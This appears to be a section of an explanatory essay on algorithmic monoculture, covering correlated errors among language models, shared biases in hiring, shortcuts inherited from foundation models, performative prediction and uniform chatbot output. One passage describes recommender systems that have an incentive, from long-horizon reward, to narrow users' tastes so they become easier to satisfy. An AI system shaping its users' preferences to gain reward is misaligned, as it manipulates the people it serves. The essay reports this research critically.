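*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If $k$ forecasters have equally variable errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

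$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}.$$

Averaging three forecasters' predictions removes only about 15% of the variance when the correlation is 0.77, compared with 53% when it is 0.2. Consulting three companies' models therefore gives much less protection than consulting three people whose individual forecasts are equally good.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may be one source of the agreement. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten models from different companies to choose between two invented job applicants, before and after post-training. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If each model had decided by a coin toss, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The models excluded 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

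Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications, since the post-trained models gave more weight to applicants' skills, degrees and previous jobs. Some of the excluded applicants were probably worse matches for the vacancy. However, eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of applicants whose graduation dates suggested they were over 45, compared with 14.5% of those who seemed to be under 35. A graduation date is an easy cue, but Bone and colleagues did not test whether the models used it because it was simple. The study also described applicants with short lists of traits instead of full CVs, and the models were fairly small, with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

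### Flaws inherited from foundation models

Developers often build many specialised systems on one foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. A shortcut in the foundation model could then appear in every system built on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for such shortcuts in image models trained without task-specific labels.

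One of these was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. The researchers used its internal description of each X-ray to train a small classifier for COVID-19. Counting both classes equally, the classifier's accuracy was 88.6% overall but only 75.2% on images from the more varied of its two sources. On those images, it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients without the disease. To find out why, the researchers traced which parts of two images made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar. In the examples they show, two COVID-19 patients' X-rays matched because both had lettering. DeGrave and colleagues had found the same kind of cue, but here it was already prominent in the foundation model before anyone trained the classifier.

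The general-purpose CLIP model had a similar weakness. A classifier built on it recognised types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, but only 80.5% when the researchers put the same logo on every picture. Two other foundation models responded strongly to people in photographs of fish and hardly at all to the fish. When the researchers kept only pictures that included people and balanced the types of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for classifiers built on one model and from 83.1% to 75.6% for those built on the other. An ordinary network trained on labelled pictures lost only two percentage points.

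Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these flaws more to the learning method than to the data. The two models that ignored the fish had learned to recognise when two cropped pictures came from the same photograph. A model can do this using the person in the middle, without learning much about the fish. Shah and colleagues' networks similarly neglected harder features. But CLIP had learned to match pictures with captions, and lettering often helps with that. Nobody measured whether any of these cues was simpler than the alternatives.

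These were laboratory tests, and a model adapted from a foundation model does not always inherit its behavior. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), systems trained on the same data reliably gave individuals more uniform outcomes, but sharing a foundation model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it.

### Systems that change what they predict

Unlike a bias toward simple internal rules, a bias toward a simpler world requires a system that can affect its surroundings. Researchers call it performative prediction when a prediction changes the outcome it is about. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Zillow, a property website whose house price estimates influence sale prices.

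A crude rule could become more accurate because people rely on it. Suppose a website estimates house prices from little more than floor area and location. If sellers rely on the estimates, prices will come to depend less on a house's other qualities, and the estimates will improve. The model will then have made the market simpler, although nobody designed it to do so.

A prediction can also make itself true. In an invented example, a lender charges people more interest if its model considers them risky, and the higher payments cause some of them to default. If the model predicts a default rate of $p$, the actual rate is

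$$0.04 + 0.5\,p.$$

A predicted default rate of 4% leads to an actual rate of 6%. If the lender retrains the model on this result, the model predicts 6% and the actual rate rises to 7%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a model's predictions change the data used to train its next version. The cycle in this example settles at 8%, where the prediction matches the actual rate. An accuracy test would therefore find nothing wrong, even though half of the defaults happen only because of the prediction.

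Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions affect them, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable. The effects of predictions can also make a model less accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that people may change their finances to get a better credit score, until the score no longer works.

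A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos a person sees, has more direct influence. Suppose a varied feed gets 50 clicks a week from a user. A narrow feed gets only 40 in the first week, but it narrows the user's tastes and gets 60 in each later week. A system that maximises clicks in the current week will choose the varied feed. Over ten weeks, the narrow feed gets 580 clicks and the varied one 500, so a system that maximises the ten-week total will choose the narrow feed.

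*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that training over long periods creates this incentive to make users easier to satisfy. It proposes using records of past behaviour to estimate, before a recommender is released, how it would change people's preferences. A recommender that must predict clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by changing them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) adds that a system may behave as if it had no incentive to change its users until developers make an apparently harmless change to how they train it.

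The evidence for this mechanism is an argument about incentives and experiments in artificial environments. To show it in a real recommender, researchers would have to compare users' tastes under different recommenders and separate the effect of the feed from changes that would have happened anyway. The incentive to favor predictable users comes from the reward, not from simplicity bias, so it would also apply to a recommender with a very complicated internal rule.

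### Uniform answers

Some people might see the sameness of chatbots' writing as a sign that AI already prefers a simpler world. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests and reports that models often repeat themselves and that different models give very similar responses, sometimes sharing long passages. In its main example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the responses reportedly formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

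Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. The rest included many comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle, and did not form a second large group. Responses about time were also among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tried.

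Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to the standard of comparison. The original study compared responses to the same request with responses to unrelated requests, which have little in common. They instead looked at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still exceeded the original study's threshold for similarity. Ordinary pairs of responses to the same request exceeded it two to three times as often, so some real uniformity remains, but nobody can say whether that uniformity is unusual without a sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the responses more varied.

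Even strong uniformity in a model's output would not show that the model prefers a simpler world. A model that compares time to a river in four out of five attempts may only be giving its most probable answer, as it was trained to do. Researchers would have evidence of a preference if they saw a model act to reduce variety around it when it could have done its task just as well without doing so. If enough people copied a model's uniform writing, human writing could become less varied even if the model had no preference at all.

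### The case for shared models

The lender example assumes that a lender accepts everyone who meets a fixed standard. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that the result changes when the number of places is fixed. If 90 employers each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. The first employer's second choice may be the next employer's first choice among those left, because the top candidate has already taken a job.

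This reply is strong where people compete for a fixed number of places. It is weaker for loans, because a bank that wrongly rejects a sound applicant need not lend the money to someone else. It does not apply to medical diagnosis, because if every hospital's model misses the same patient's disease, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result.

Some applicants can benefit when employers share a model. In simulated job markets with a fixed number of places, Kim and colleagues found that applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred if all the employers used the same language model, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. Sharing a model also made applying widely less useful. An applicant who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as one who sent only one when employers decided at random, but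 only about twice as likely when employers shared a model.

Employers can face a trade-off between accuracy and variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for each employer alone. This is because independent evaluations together contain more information than a single shared one. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, however, employers hired the best applicants when they used the newest language models, which were more accurate but also more alike than a random selection of models. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many different algorithms into one shared system to keep the benefits of variety, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

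A shared model may also make fewer errors than the people or systems it replaces. If ten lenders each wrongly rejected 10% of creditworthy applicants independently, a shared model with a 5% error rate would halve the number of wrong rejections. But it would leave 5% of creditworthy applicants unable to get a loan from any of the ten, when almost none were rejected by all of them before. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse ten rejections are than one, and on the real error rates, which someone has to measure for each use.

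Another advantage is that flaws can be corrected centrally. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm. The experiments with CLIP give this some support. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to lettering, the truck classifier's accuracy on pictures with the logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. The same repair could help other systems built on that model. But Kauffmann and colleagues warn that a known flaw may persist because developers release new versions only occasionally and retraining is expensive. A correction also doesn't help people who have already lost a job or a loan.

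Monitoring can miss racial disparities in individual positions if it only measures results across all positions combined. The vendor in the hiring study tried to remove bias from each of its models, and its own published analysis found no racial differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Those guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a possible problem if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that 10.6% fell below the 80% threshold for Black applicants by a statistically reliable margin.

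Checking each position would not reveal that the same person kept failing at different companies. No single employer has the records to see this, so Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard tests across employers. For language models, some of the data already exist. Kim and colleagues note that public leaderboards test many models on the same questions, so leaderboard operators could measure how often the models make the same mistake.
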